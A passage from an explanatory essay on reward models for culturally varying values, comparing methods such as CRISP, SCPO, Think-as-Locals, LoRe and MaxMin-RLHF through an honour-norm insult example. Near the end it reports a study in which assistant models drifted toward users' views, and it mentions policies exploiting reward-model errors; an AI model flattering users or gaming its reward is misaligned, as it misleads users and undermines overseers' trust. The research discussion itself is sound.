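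But the annotators also saw the written norm, so their ratings can only show whether an answer fits the sentence "people open a gift when they receive it", not whether Germans actually expect this. If the norm were out of date, or if half the country ignored it, the two annotators and the language model would all give the wrong rating. CultureForest is better evidence than NormCompass because CRISP did not learn from CultureForest's verifier, but CultureForest also checks answers against written norms. None of these results comes from asking people in the culture what they think of the answers.

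This may be tolerable for etiquette, since few people suffer if a policy is wrong about presents, and guests can recover from a mistake. Honour norms are more contested and the stakes are higher, so a developer would want local people to approve both the record and a sample of the ratings before training on them.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted the NormCompass scenarios by whether the policy had identified the norm in its reasons before training. Where it had missed the norm, the average rating rose from 2.29 to 3.17 with CRISP. Where it had stated the norm clearly, the rating fell from 4.77 to 4.44, or to 4.63 with norm supervision. This could mean that training on the CRISP score makes a policy worse on norms it could already identify, and that norm supervision reduces this loss. But the sorting relied on a single sampled answer per scenario, and a group chosen because it did well will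 usually do a little worse the next time, with or without training.

### SCPO: learning from the labels a general model gets wrong

For SCPO (steerable cultural preference optimisation), Oh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, using labels from that country's PRISM participants. Someone tells the system the culture by choosing which model to use. Every model starts as a copy of a "global" reward model, which other developers had trained on broad preference data. Oh and colleagues treat the global model's scores as a stand-in for mainstream opinion, without assuming that those scores are right.

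Many of a country's labels match what the global model already predicts. For example, everyone prefers clear instructions for mowing a lawn to muddled ones. SCPO therefore computes the probability that the global model assigns to each annotator's choice and discards the pair if that probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the labels that contradict the global model remain.

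The pairs that remain don't count equally. Write r_g for the global model's score, A for the answer the annotator chose and B for the one the annotator rejected. The weight of the pair is

W = min(exp([r_g(x, A) − r_g(x, B)] / T), 1)

and training multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for that pair by W. The number T, called the temperature, sets how fast the weight falls as the contradiction grows. At a temperature of 1, a pair in which the global model scores the chosen answer 1 point lower has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the chosen answer scores 4 points lower, the weight is e⁻⁴, or 0.02. (Oh and colleagues define "divergence" the other way round at one point in their text, but the formula and their worked examples agree that a stronger contradiction counts for less.)

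Suppose that an annotator from a community with strong honour norms prefers answering the insult publicly to ignoring it, and that the global model scores ignoring it 4 points higher. That label gets a weight of 0.02. If the same annotator prefers a slightly more formal tone, and the global model scores the less formal one 1 point higher, that label gets a weight of 0.37. The reward model would learn the community's preferences about tone long before its views on insults.

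Ordinary training does roughly the reverse, because the Bradley–Terry penalty pushes hardest on the labels to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. At the start, its push is 98 per cent of the maximum on the insult label and 73 per cent on the tone label. SCPO's weights reduce these figures to about 2 and 27 per cent.

Collecting more labels about insults wouldn't solve the problem. Say that four in five members of the community prefer the public answer, and that the developer uses the weights without the filter. The four fifths each count 0.018, while the one fifth who agree with the global model count 1. The best-fitting scores then predict that the share preferring the public answer is

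(0.8 × 0.018) / (0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.07

A norm that 80 per cent of the community holds thus appears in the reward model as the opinion of 7 per cent.

The filter introduces a different error. It discards the labels of everyone who preferred ignoring, because the global model predicted their choice, and keeps only labels for the public answer. The remaining labels would also all favor the public answer if only one member in five had preferred it, so the developer can no longer tell a majority's norm from the view of a few dissenters.

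### What SCPO gains

Oh and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with labels from participants it had not trained on, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They also reported accuracy on just those labels that contradict the global model, which the global model gets wrong by definition. These are the averages for the seven countries, with a small global model from the OpenAssistant project:

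| Reward model | All labels | Labels that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.55 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's labels | 62.12 | 27.37 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 63.01 |
| Weights only | 61.13 | 18.21 |
| Filter and weights | 62.72 | 40.57 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 |

Using the filter alone produces a model that does worse than guessing. The model trains only on cases where the global model was wrong, so it learns to contradict the global model even where people in the country agree with it. The weights reduce this tendency.

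Tuned SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points. Oh and colleagues got this result by raising the filter's threshold to 0.7, which also lets in pairs that the global model mildly agrees with. These make up about three in ten of the pairs kept, so the best version no longer trains only on pairs that contradict the global model. Discarding the same number of pairs at random scored about 3.5 points lower, which supports the filter. However, the paper describes only a training set and a test set, and compares settings by their test results, so the tuned figure may be slightly too high.

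With a larger and more recent global model, Tülu 3, the gain disappeared. The global model scored 62.55, ordinary fine-tuning 62.86 and tuned SCPO 61.79. Using the weights alone gave the best average, 63.01, but the differences are small. SCPO did improve the match with national survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, from 82.99 to 89.68 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Oh and colleagues ran that test only for four countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM, and the match became slightly worse in one of them, Australia.

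For honour norms, the right-hand column matters more than the overall average. Where a country's participants contradict the global model, the tuned version still gives the global model's answer about 71 per cent of the time, hardly less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The untuned version is 0.7 points less accurate overall but gets 12 points more of these contradictions right. A developer building separate models to represent differences between countries would have good reason to prefer the untuned version.

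Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on the contradictions may be a sign of a skewed model rather than success. They suspect that labels that strongly contradict the global model are often mistakes or extreme views. Some of the most divergent responses in PRISM support this suspicion, including advice on slicing a cheesecake that breaks off into stray computer code. But the most divergent responses also include the blunt opinion that New Zealand's National Party is for white middle-aged people, which someone may well have preferred deliberately.

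The global model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked whether it was too late in life to start learning Japanese. One reply offered encouragement, and in the other the assistant claimed to be 58 and fascinated by Japan. The participant preferred the encouragement, but the global model scored it 6.25 points lower than the other reply. At a temperature of 1, SCPO therefore gives this sensible label a weight of 0.002.

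SCPO's weights help when a norm is dangerous. If an annotator prefers a reply that tells a brother to punish his sister, the global model will probably reject that reply strongly, and SCPO will nearly ignore the label. But the formula measures only distance from mainstream opinion, so SCPO will also nearly ignore the label of a man who wants a person who insulted his mother to be answered in public and without violence. A harm limit, which restricts harmful answers regardless of cultural norms, can separate these two cases because someone has to state what the harm is.

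### Think-as-Locals: criteria before the verdict

CRISP and SCPO both output only a number, which doesn't show why one answer scored higher than another. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a generative reward model, a language model that compares two answers in words and then names the better one. (They are not the team that collected Community Alignment.) They had found that many reward models' scores depend more on surface features, such as the language of an answer, than on its cultural content.

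The Think-as-Locals method has the model first list criteria for the question, giving each a weight and a reason for choosing it. Its instructions are to include cultural awareness and fairness wherever they apply. The model then compares the two answers on each criterion, quoting or summarising both, and gives a verdict. For the insult, it might give half the weight to the family's standing with its neighbours, a third to avoiding violence and the rest to clarity.

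Training uses GRPO, with the reward model itself now in the role of the policy. For each pair, it writes eight sets of criteria and verdicts, and earns two rewards for each:

- The correctness reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
- The appropriateness reward measures how much the written criteria helped. It is the probability that the model gives to the right verdict after writing the criteria, minus the probability it gives without them.

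Suppose the label favours the elder reply over ignoring the insult, and the model would give the elder reply a probability of 0.60 without reasoning. Criteria that raise this to 0.90 earn a positive appropriateness reward, and criteria that lower it to 0.50 earn a negative one. Removing the correctness reward reduced accuracy the most. Removing the appropriateness reward made the length of the reasoning erratic.

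The name "appropriateness" overstates what the second reward measures. No one from the culture reads the criteria, and any reasoning that leads to the labelled verdict earns the same reward. For example, the criteria "an apology through the elder restores the family's standing" and "men there are hot-headed and need supervision" could both raise the probability of the elder reply. The second is a stereotype, but training would reward it just as much.

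The published results cover Arabic, Chinese and Japanese on two benchmarks. CARB, from the same researchers, tests cultural awareness by having the reward model pick the one suitable answer among four. M-RewardBench tests general abilities in many languages.

| Reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters, as published | 77.8 | 54.6 |
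| RM-R1, retrained on comparable data | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Think-as-Locals, 7 billion parameters | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Think-as-Locals, 32 billion parameters | 89.5 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, without further training | 92.3 | 76.0 |

On CARB, the smaller Think-as-Locals model outscores a general model more than thirty times its size and gains 16 points over the model it started from. Most of that gain probably comes from the training data. Retraining RM-R1, an earlier reward model that also reasons before it judges, on comparable data raised its CARB score by 21 points. Think-as-Locals scores about 3 points higher than the retrained RM-R1.

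The training data also resemble the test, because 15,459 of the 34,652 training items came from the construction of CARB. In CARB, a strong language model writes most of the suitable answers using the right cultural reference material, and other models write many of the unsuitable ones using material about a different culture. A reward model trained on thousands of such items can learn to recognize answers written from the wrong material. Another 11,865 items came from CARE, a dataset in which native annotators rated answers for cultural fit, so Think-as-Locals, unlike CRISP, learns partly from members of the cultures concerned.

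In one of the paper's examples, the model must pick the realistic observation about Chinese etiquette from answers that differ on whether guests should arrive on time or slightly late. The untrained model chose "slightly late". The trained model wrote criteria that gave 60 per cent of the weight to accuracy, 30 to relevance and 10 to completeness, and correctly chose "on time". Those criteria would suit a question about any country. The model answered correctly because it had already learned the custom, and the criteria only made it give that knowledge priority. A model that has never learned how people in a particular town treat insults will still write fluent criteria when asked, but they won't supply the missing knowledge.

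A developer can show written criteria to someone from the culture and ask whether they are right, which is impossible with a bare score. If the criteria leave out the family's standing, a local reader will notice. But the criteria may not reflect what produced the verdict, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with the verdicts themselves.

Because Think-as-Locals compares answers without scoring them, it could reproduce circular preferences, which no set of scores can fit. A best-of-N system would then need a separate rule for choosing an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the verdicts but did not report training a policy on them, so it is unknown whether this reward would remain reliable under the optimization pressure that made Skywork's fail.

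### What the three methods take for granted

| Method | How the system is told the culture | Who supplies the labels | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | The culture's name is part of the input | A language model with a written norm | The written norm is accurate and holds across the culture |
| SCPO | Someone selects the country's own model | People in that country | Strong contradictions of the global model are mostly errors or extremes |
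| Think-as-Locals | The question's language and content suggest it | Native annotators and language models | The language model already knows the norm |

SCPO's assumption is the hardest to accept for honour norms, because a deep moral difference would look like a strong contradiction of mainstream opinion. CRISP's assumption is easier to check, because a developer can take the written record to the community, correct it and generate new labels within hours, while a mistaken weight inside SCPO stays invisible. Think-as-Locals depends on a language model's knowledge of the community, which is most likely to be missing when the community is small or poorly documented.

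The methods could also be combined. A reward model could learn the content of a norm from CRISP's labels and then be corrected with a few hundred local judgments. Ordinary fine-tuning would be safer for the second step, since it did nearly as well as SCPO with the small model and slightly better with the larger one, and it doesn't shrink the labels that matter most. Nobody has published a test of this combination on moral questions.

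All three methods depend on being given the right culture, and even then they can fail to represent disagreement within it. If people in a town disagree about the insult, a CRISP record will normally contain one side's norm, and Think-as-Locals learns to match a label with a single winner. SCPO's filter may keep only the side that the global model failed to predict.

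## Learning differences in values without culture labels

A culture label can be wrong, too coarse or, as with the insulted user, missing. The label "Greek" would cover both people who care about defending the family's name and people who only think that everyone else does. Wu and Bodhwani add that the meaning of a demographic label can change between surveys, and that a label doesn't explain why a person holds a belief. They think labels are safest for defining a population and checking results on it.

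A latent-preference reward model uses people's choices, rather than culture labels, to look for differences in their values. Some methods give each answer a distribution of scores. Others infer a profile of each person from their choices.

### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from what they call hidden context: anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's culture is hidden context, and so is the way the annotator read the instructions. The method therefore gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version this is a normal curve with mean r and spread s, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

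P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Wider spreads pull the prediction toward 50 per cent. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the curve for "ignore the insult" can have two peaks. In both versions the spread stands for disagreement, not for a shortage of data, so more labels don't necessarily shrink it.

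Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the HH dataset without telling the model which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. With normal curves, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the mixture. Researchers could tell from the drop that the input was missing some information, but they could not tell from it what that information was.

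The spread can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25 per cent of prompts written to trick an assistant. The version with evenly spaced scores did so on 32 per cent. That rate fell to 13 per cent when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom hundredth of their score distributions.

### Why the spread needs an anchor

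The normal-curve version has a flaw that more comparisons can't fix. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that 76 per cent of annotators will choose A. It predicts the same percentage if A's mean and both spreads are 10 instead. The developer therefore can't learn how large a disagreement is from comparisons alone.

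The multiplier, like the added constant in Bradley–Terry scores, can differ from prompt to prompt. A spread of 3 on the insult and 1 on lawn-mowing therefore doesn't prove that people disagree more about insults than about lawn-mowing.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether the answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. In moral data these might mean "acceptable" and "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who put an answer above the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to those shares, then

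s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 70 per cent of people find ignoring the insult at least acceptable and 40 per cent find it good, while 91 per cent find the elder reply at least acceptable and 26 per cent find it good. Both replies then have a mean of about 0.35, so the model predicts an even split between them. But the spread is 2.57 for ignoring and 1.01 for the elder reply, because more people find ignoring good and more find it unacceptable.

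The thresholds also mark the point at which an answer becomes acceptable, which Bradley–Terry scores do not. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable", and communities may differ in what they mean by it, just as they differ in how they use rating scales.

For their experiments, Fang and colleagues used four datasets in which annotators or language-model judges had often split over the same pair. With HelpSteer3 as the training data and a base model of 3 billion parameters, these were the accuracies on two general benchmarks:

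| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| Normal curves, no anchors | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Normal curves, anchors from a reward model | 82.7 | 63.0 |
| Normal curves, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8 | 61.4 |

Without anchors, the normal curves did not improve on Bradley–Terry. Anchors raised accuracy, but not on every benchmark. With the MultiPref dataset, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7 to 80.4 per cent but lowered it on PPE-P from 59.3 to 58.2 per cent. In reinforcement learning, policies trained on the anchored scores stayed stable, while those trained on unanchored normal curves soon began to exploit errors in the reward.

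However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, and a further reward model graded the trained policies. The experiments therefore show that anchors bring a reward model closer to a common standard of quality, but not that the fitted spread matches how much people disagree. Showing this for honour norms would require anchor labels from the communities concerned.

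Even an accurate spread describes each reply separately. The formula treats the scores of two replies as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like the public answer are the same people who dislike ignoring the insult. To represent that, the model has to track each person's preferences across replies.

### A profile for each annotator

Two methods from 2024 learn how people's values differ without using culture labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, in which one network compresses a person's past choices into a short list of numbers and a second network uses that list to score answers. *PAL* (2024) gives each person an ideal point, a position in a space of possible answers, and predicts that they will prefer whichever answer lies closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of a few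 prototypes that all the annotators share. An and Du note that political scientists have long used ideal points to describe voters.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design. The model gives each answer several component scores, which are the same for everyone, and adds them up using weights specific to each person. Each person's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Training fits the components and weights together, using only the choices and an ID for the person who made each choice.

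Suppose the model has two components. Ignoring the insult scores 2 on component 1 and −1 on component 2, and answering publicly scores −1 and 2. For an annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. Here are the results for that annotator and one other:

| Weights on components 1 and 2 | Ignore the insult | Answer publicly | Predicted chance of choosing to ignore |
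|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 86% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 23% |

The same component scores produce opposite rankings for the two people, even though the model receives no information about where either one lives. Other people's profiles can fall between these two. If the elder reply scores 1 on both components, its overall score is 1 for everybody, and it ranks first for anyone whose weight on component 1 is between one third and two thirds.

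For a new annotator, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights. Someone who chose the public answer in three of four pairs like this one would get a weight of about 0.32 on component 1. Someone who chose it all four times would get a weight of 0, though four choices are little evidence for that estimate.

The second annotator's weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that their values are "70 per cent honour". Suppose the component scores were instead 3.5 and −2.5 for ignoring, and −2.5 and 3.5 for the public answer. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would then give this annotator the same totals, −0.1 and 1.1. The choices don't determine which set of components is right. The order of the two annotators stays the same with either set, so comparing people's weights is safer than reading them as amounts.

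Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM. They fitted the components to the choices of 643 participants, then fitted weights for another 643 from about four comparisons each. The figures are the percentages of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Reward model | Participants used to fit the model | New participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.8 | 57.3 |
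| One pooled model | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 |

VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model on new people, while LoRe did 10 points better. The differences were smaller in a second test, on workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 labels from each training worker, LoRe averaged 65.6 per cent, PAL 64.5 and the pooled model 60.0.

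A gain of 10 points from four comparisons is surprisingly large, but testing against a pooled model can't show how much of it comes from knowing the individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a better control, which predicts each person's choices with the profile of another person picked at random. If a Lebanese shopkeeper's choices can be predicted as well from a Texan student's weights as from her own, her weights contain nothing specific to her.

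*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how VPL can collapse, so that a person's profile no longer depends on what they chose. The paper checks for this by reversing all of a person's choices and seeing how the profile changes. A working profile should become its mirror image, but a collapsed one hardly changes. A developer could run the same check on an annotator who always chose the public answer.

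### Profiles from anonymous labels

VPL, PAL and LoRe all need a record of which labels came from the same person. Annotators who would be in danger if someone recognised them may not want even that recorded. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) propose a method called P3L that can work without this record in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*.

P3L represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one. It pools these differences from everyone and runs a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite become two possible preferences. When a new user answers some questions, the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict those answers.

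Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot tasks, with simulated users who each cared about one goal. In the hardest task, a robot in a kitchen could do four different jobs, and each user wanted one of them:

| Method | Knows who gave each label | Choices predicted correctly | Robot did the job the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | No | 55% | 0% |
| VPL | Yes | 52% | 10% |
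| P3L | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| P3L | No | 72% | 5% |

Without identities, P3L predicted 72 per cent of choices, but the robot trained on its scores almost never did the right job. On an easier task, in which a robot arm reached for one of four targets, P3L without identities predicted 93.5 per cent of choices, and its policies performed nearly as well as those trained with identities. None of these experiments asked people to judge texts or moral questions.

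The arithmetic may also cause a problem for moral data. Reversing a label flips the sign of a difference but leaves it on the same line. So if opposing labels roughly balance, the directions depend almost entirely on how the options differ rather than on which ones people preferred. If the public replies in a dataset are short and the others long, the leading direction could be length even if no annotator cares about length.

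Anonymous comparisons also don't show whether annotators are indifferent between two options or divided over them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no estimation method can fix this while annotators are forced to choose. Developers can get some of the missing information by letting annotators abstain.

### Honour, length or tone

Component 2 in the worked example favours answering publicly, so it might represent an honour norm. But if the public reply is two blunt sentences and the advice to ignore the insult is three gentle paragraphs, component 2 might equally represent a preference for short answers or a dislike of being soothed, because all three explanations predict the same choice.

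These tastes are common in preference data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31 per cent of annotators' written reasons mentioned answer length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a modest length bias, and slightly more joy and love in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, although no single feature explained the choices. More generally, Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component can predict choices well without matching any stable value or social group. They recommend checking whether it reappears when the model is fitted to a different sample of the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything beyond simple descriptors or a few earlier answers.

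A developer could separate honour from style by rewriting the replies. They could write short and long versions of both the advice to answer the insult publicly and the advice to ignore it, in blunt and gentle tones. Component 2 is tracking what a reply advises if it gives high scores to every version of the public answer, and length if it gives high scores to the short versions of both.

Another approach is to name the components from the reasons people give for their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models condense these reasons into a few named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. An annotator who writes "his mother is left to face the neighbours alone" provides evidence about honour that the choice alone doesn't. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) asks people to rate how well a written description fits the prompts that a component handles. This would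 be a weaker check for honour norms, because a component could handle questions about insults and still reward gentle answers to them.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, avoids the naming problem by setting the components by hand. She uses six moral foundations from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Her annotators are simulated, so she could compare their fitted profiles with the true ones. After 20 comparisons per annotator, the fitted profiles ordered 86 to 91 per cent of answer pairs correctly, depending on the group. She also allows negative weights, so the same foundation can raise one person's score for an answer and lower another's. But honour isn't one of the six foundations, and she notes that components learned from data don't come with an interpretation.

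### Checking profiles against an honour scale

The most convincing evidence would come from people who have compared answers and filled in an honour questionnaire. The researchers would fit each person's profile from the comparisons alone, then test whether people with more weight on component 2 score higher on the questionnaire.

The questionnaire should measure personal values separately from perceived norms, and concern for the family's reputation separately from approval of retaliation. The researchers should also measure each person's preferences for response length and tone on questions unrelated to honour. If component 2 correlates more strongly with those preferences than with the honour scores, it shouldn't be labelled "honour".

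The correlation has to hold within each community as well as across them. Suppose the replies are shorter in Turkish than in English, and Turkish annotators have higher honour scores. A component for length could then correlate with honour across the two countries but not within either one.

An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 people in each community. Each person would have to judge far more pairs than the four available for a typical PRISM participant, because random error in the profiles weakens the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5, but only 40 per cent of the variation in the profiles and 80 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores reflects real differences between people, the expected correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28.

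No published test of this kind that uses an honour scale has been found so far. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has questionnaire data on 19 general values from 959 Americans, but it uses those data to build its value profiles, not to check profiles inferred from choices.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) comes closer because it compares what people say they want from an AI system with what they reward when they rate its answers. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although it did not appear in the survey. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, but the relative order of people's stated priorities added no detectable information about how much length mattered to them. An unnamed component learned from such ratings could easily represent length, and a questionnaire about values alone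 might not reveal that.

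## Deciding which norm the system should follow

Even if a developer knew from the surveys and profiles exactly how much every person valued every possible reply, the developer would still have to choose what the assistant tells the insulted user.

An example with invented scores shows how much the choice of norm matters. In a society, 60 per cent of people belong to a "restraint" group and 40 per cent to a "retaliation" group. Each group rates four replies from 0 to 10. A given score is assumed to mean the same in both groups, which real labels can't guarantee. The fourth reply tells the user to hit the man.

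| Reply | Restraint group (60%) | Retaliation group (40%) | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the insult | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Seek an apology through the elder | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Answer publicly | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Hit the man | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |

The retaliation group is deliberately extreme. In the surveys by Vignoles and colleagues, people could care strongly about their family's reputation without approving of retaliation.

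### What five rules choose

- **Maximise the average.** The elder wins with 6.6.
- **Protect the worst-served group.** The elder wins again, because its lower score is 6 and no other reply's is above 3.
- **Follow the user's community.** A user from the restraint group hears that he should ignore the insult, and one from the retaliation group that he should hit the man.
- **Present several views.** The user reads the case for each reply and decides for himself.
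- **Apply a harm limit first.** The system removes the advice to hit the man, then uses one of the other rules. Following the retaliation group now leads to the public answer, which costs that group one point.

The average favours the elder only because of the sizes of the groups. If the retaliation group made up more than 57 per cent of the society, the public answer would have the highest average. Above 75 per cent, hitting the man would have the highest average, so averaging can select violence if enough people want it.

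Voting gives a different result. Freedman has a jury of personal reward models rank the candidate answers, then picks a winner by instant-runoff voting. She also compares three other voting rules, including Borda count. If her jurors ranked the four replies by the scores above, all four rules would choose ignoring the insult, because 60 per cent rank it first and a ranking doesn't show how much the others dislike it. Freedman argues for voting because people can inspect and dispute an explicit rule, while pooled training hides the rule it uses.

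Voters may also lie about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that nobody gains by lying if the system picks one voter at random and follows that voter's preferences. With these scores, this system would recommend violence 40 per cent of the time.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a theorem about how much a group loses when developers train on pooled labels. They compare the pooled policy with one trained for that group alone, and score both with the group's own reward model. The difference is at least

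λ / (64 τ² L) × ε × (1 − η) / D²

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. As before, τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and λ, L and D are constants that describe the reward model and the training objective.

With only two groups and one pair of replies, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. If one group chooses to ignore the insult 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, ε is 0.8. If the groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of the society, the guaranteed loss, ε × (1 − η), is 0.32 for the larger group and 0.48 for the smaller, which is one and a half times as much. If one group is ten times the size of the other, the smaller group's guaranteed loss is ten times as large.

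Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies to more than pooling. If the groups want different things, any single policy will serve at least one group worse than a policy made for that group. The elder reply, for example, leaves the restraint group one point below its favourite reply and the retaliation group four points below. A max-min rule only changes how the loss is divided between the groups.

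The algorithm has two stages. The first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups without using culture labels. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The second stage trains the policy. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score, with the usual KL penalty.

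Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. After four rounds, the first stage had sorted every simulated annotator correctly. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained policies' answers beat the original model's, on 50 prompts. These are the win rates in per cent for three pairs of groups:

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
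|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, ten A for every B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The pooled policies served group B badly when it was small. For the first pair, when group A outnumbered group B ten to one, the pooled reward model predicted only 42 per cent of group B's choices, which is worse than guessing. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups, but its annotators seem to have come equally from each, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points there, and 50 prompts are too few to be sure of the smaller gains. It was also possible for one policy to beat the original model for both groups, which may be harder when one group wants a fight and the other wants to prevent it.

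Finding the worst-served group requires comparing scores between groups. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model could change which group the algorithm protects.

The rule can also be very sensitive to small groups. Suppose one person in a hundred resents the elder's influence and scores ignoring at 5, the elder at 2, the public answer at 4 and hitting the man at 0. The elder's lowest score falls to 2, so the rule switches to the public answer, whose lowest score is still 3. Each person in the small group gains 2 points, while each person in the restraint group, which is about sixty times larger, loses 4. *Algorithmic Impact* describes a compromise that maximises the average score while limiting how badly any person or group may do. Somebody still has to set that limit, but with a floor of 2 the elder would win again.

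A max-min policy can also randomize its advice. With the original two groups and no KL penalty, the best policy recommends the elder six times in seven and the public answer once in seven, which gives both groups an average score of 6.43. A user who gets the public answer might fairly object that his advice was chosen to balance other people's scores.

### Following the user or showing him the disagreement

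The user has to live with his neighbours, which is a good reason for the system to follow his community's norm. If he will lose customers or marriage prospects by staying silent, advice that ignores this is bad even by his own standards. However, he may be the only person on his street who hates the norm, and he might be asking an assistant because he can't say so to anyone nearby.

Following the views a user expresses has a different problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that an assistant can appear to represent many views while giving each user only his own. If one user says a real man hits back and another says only fools do, an agreeable assistant will tell each he is right, so neither will encounter the other's view even though both appear across its conversations.

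Vishwarupe and colleagues want an assistant to say when its view is one of several, to point out conflicts between values, and to change its mind only for principled reasons. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move toward the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions for principled reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the test depends on someone's idea of a principled reason, which is also open to dispute.

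Presenting several views matches what researchers call Overton pluralism, in which answers cover the range of reasonable views. The advice to hit the man is the first choice of 40 per cent of the invented society, so excluding it as unreasonable requires a judgment based on something other than popularity. Distributional pluralism, which matches the proportions of views in a population, would give that advice in 40 per cent of answers if it matched people's first choices.

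Showing several views is often the best choice when the assistant doesn't know where the user lives. The assistant can describe what the user's neighbours may think of each reply and what each might lead to. This approach is less suitable when the user needs help quickly, and the assistant can end up listing options to avoid saying that one of them is dangerous.

### The people who have no score

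The table includes no score from the man who would be hit, and adding one wouldn't protect him. In a society where the retaliation group makes up 80 per cent, hitting him has an average score of 8.0, and answering him publicly has 7.8. If he counts as one person in a hundred and gives hitting a 0 and the public answer a 5, hitting him still has the higher average, at 7.92 to 7.77.

The people affected have different kinds of claim. The user can reasonably expect advice that takes his values seriously, especially where he alone bears the consequences. His neighbours can expect the assistant to describe their norms accurately, and they have an interest in avoiding a feud. But neither his approval nor theirs permits anyone to injure a third person. The man at risk has a claim to safety whether or not he holds the right norm or was asked to label answers. The user's mother has a claim too, since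 people are planning to defend her name and she may not want them to.

A rule that adds up scores treats all these claims as amounts of the same thing, while a harm limit requires a reply to satisfy the claim to safety before anyone compares scores.

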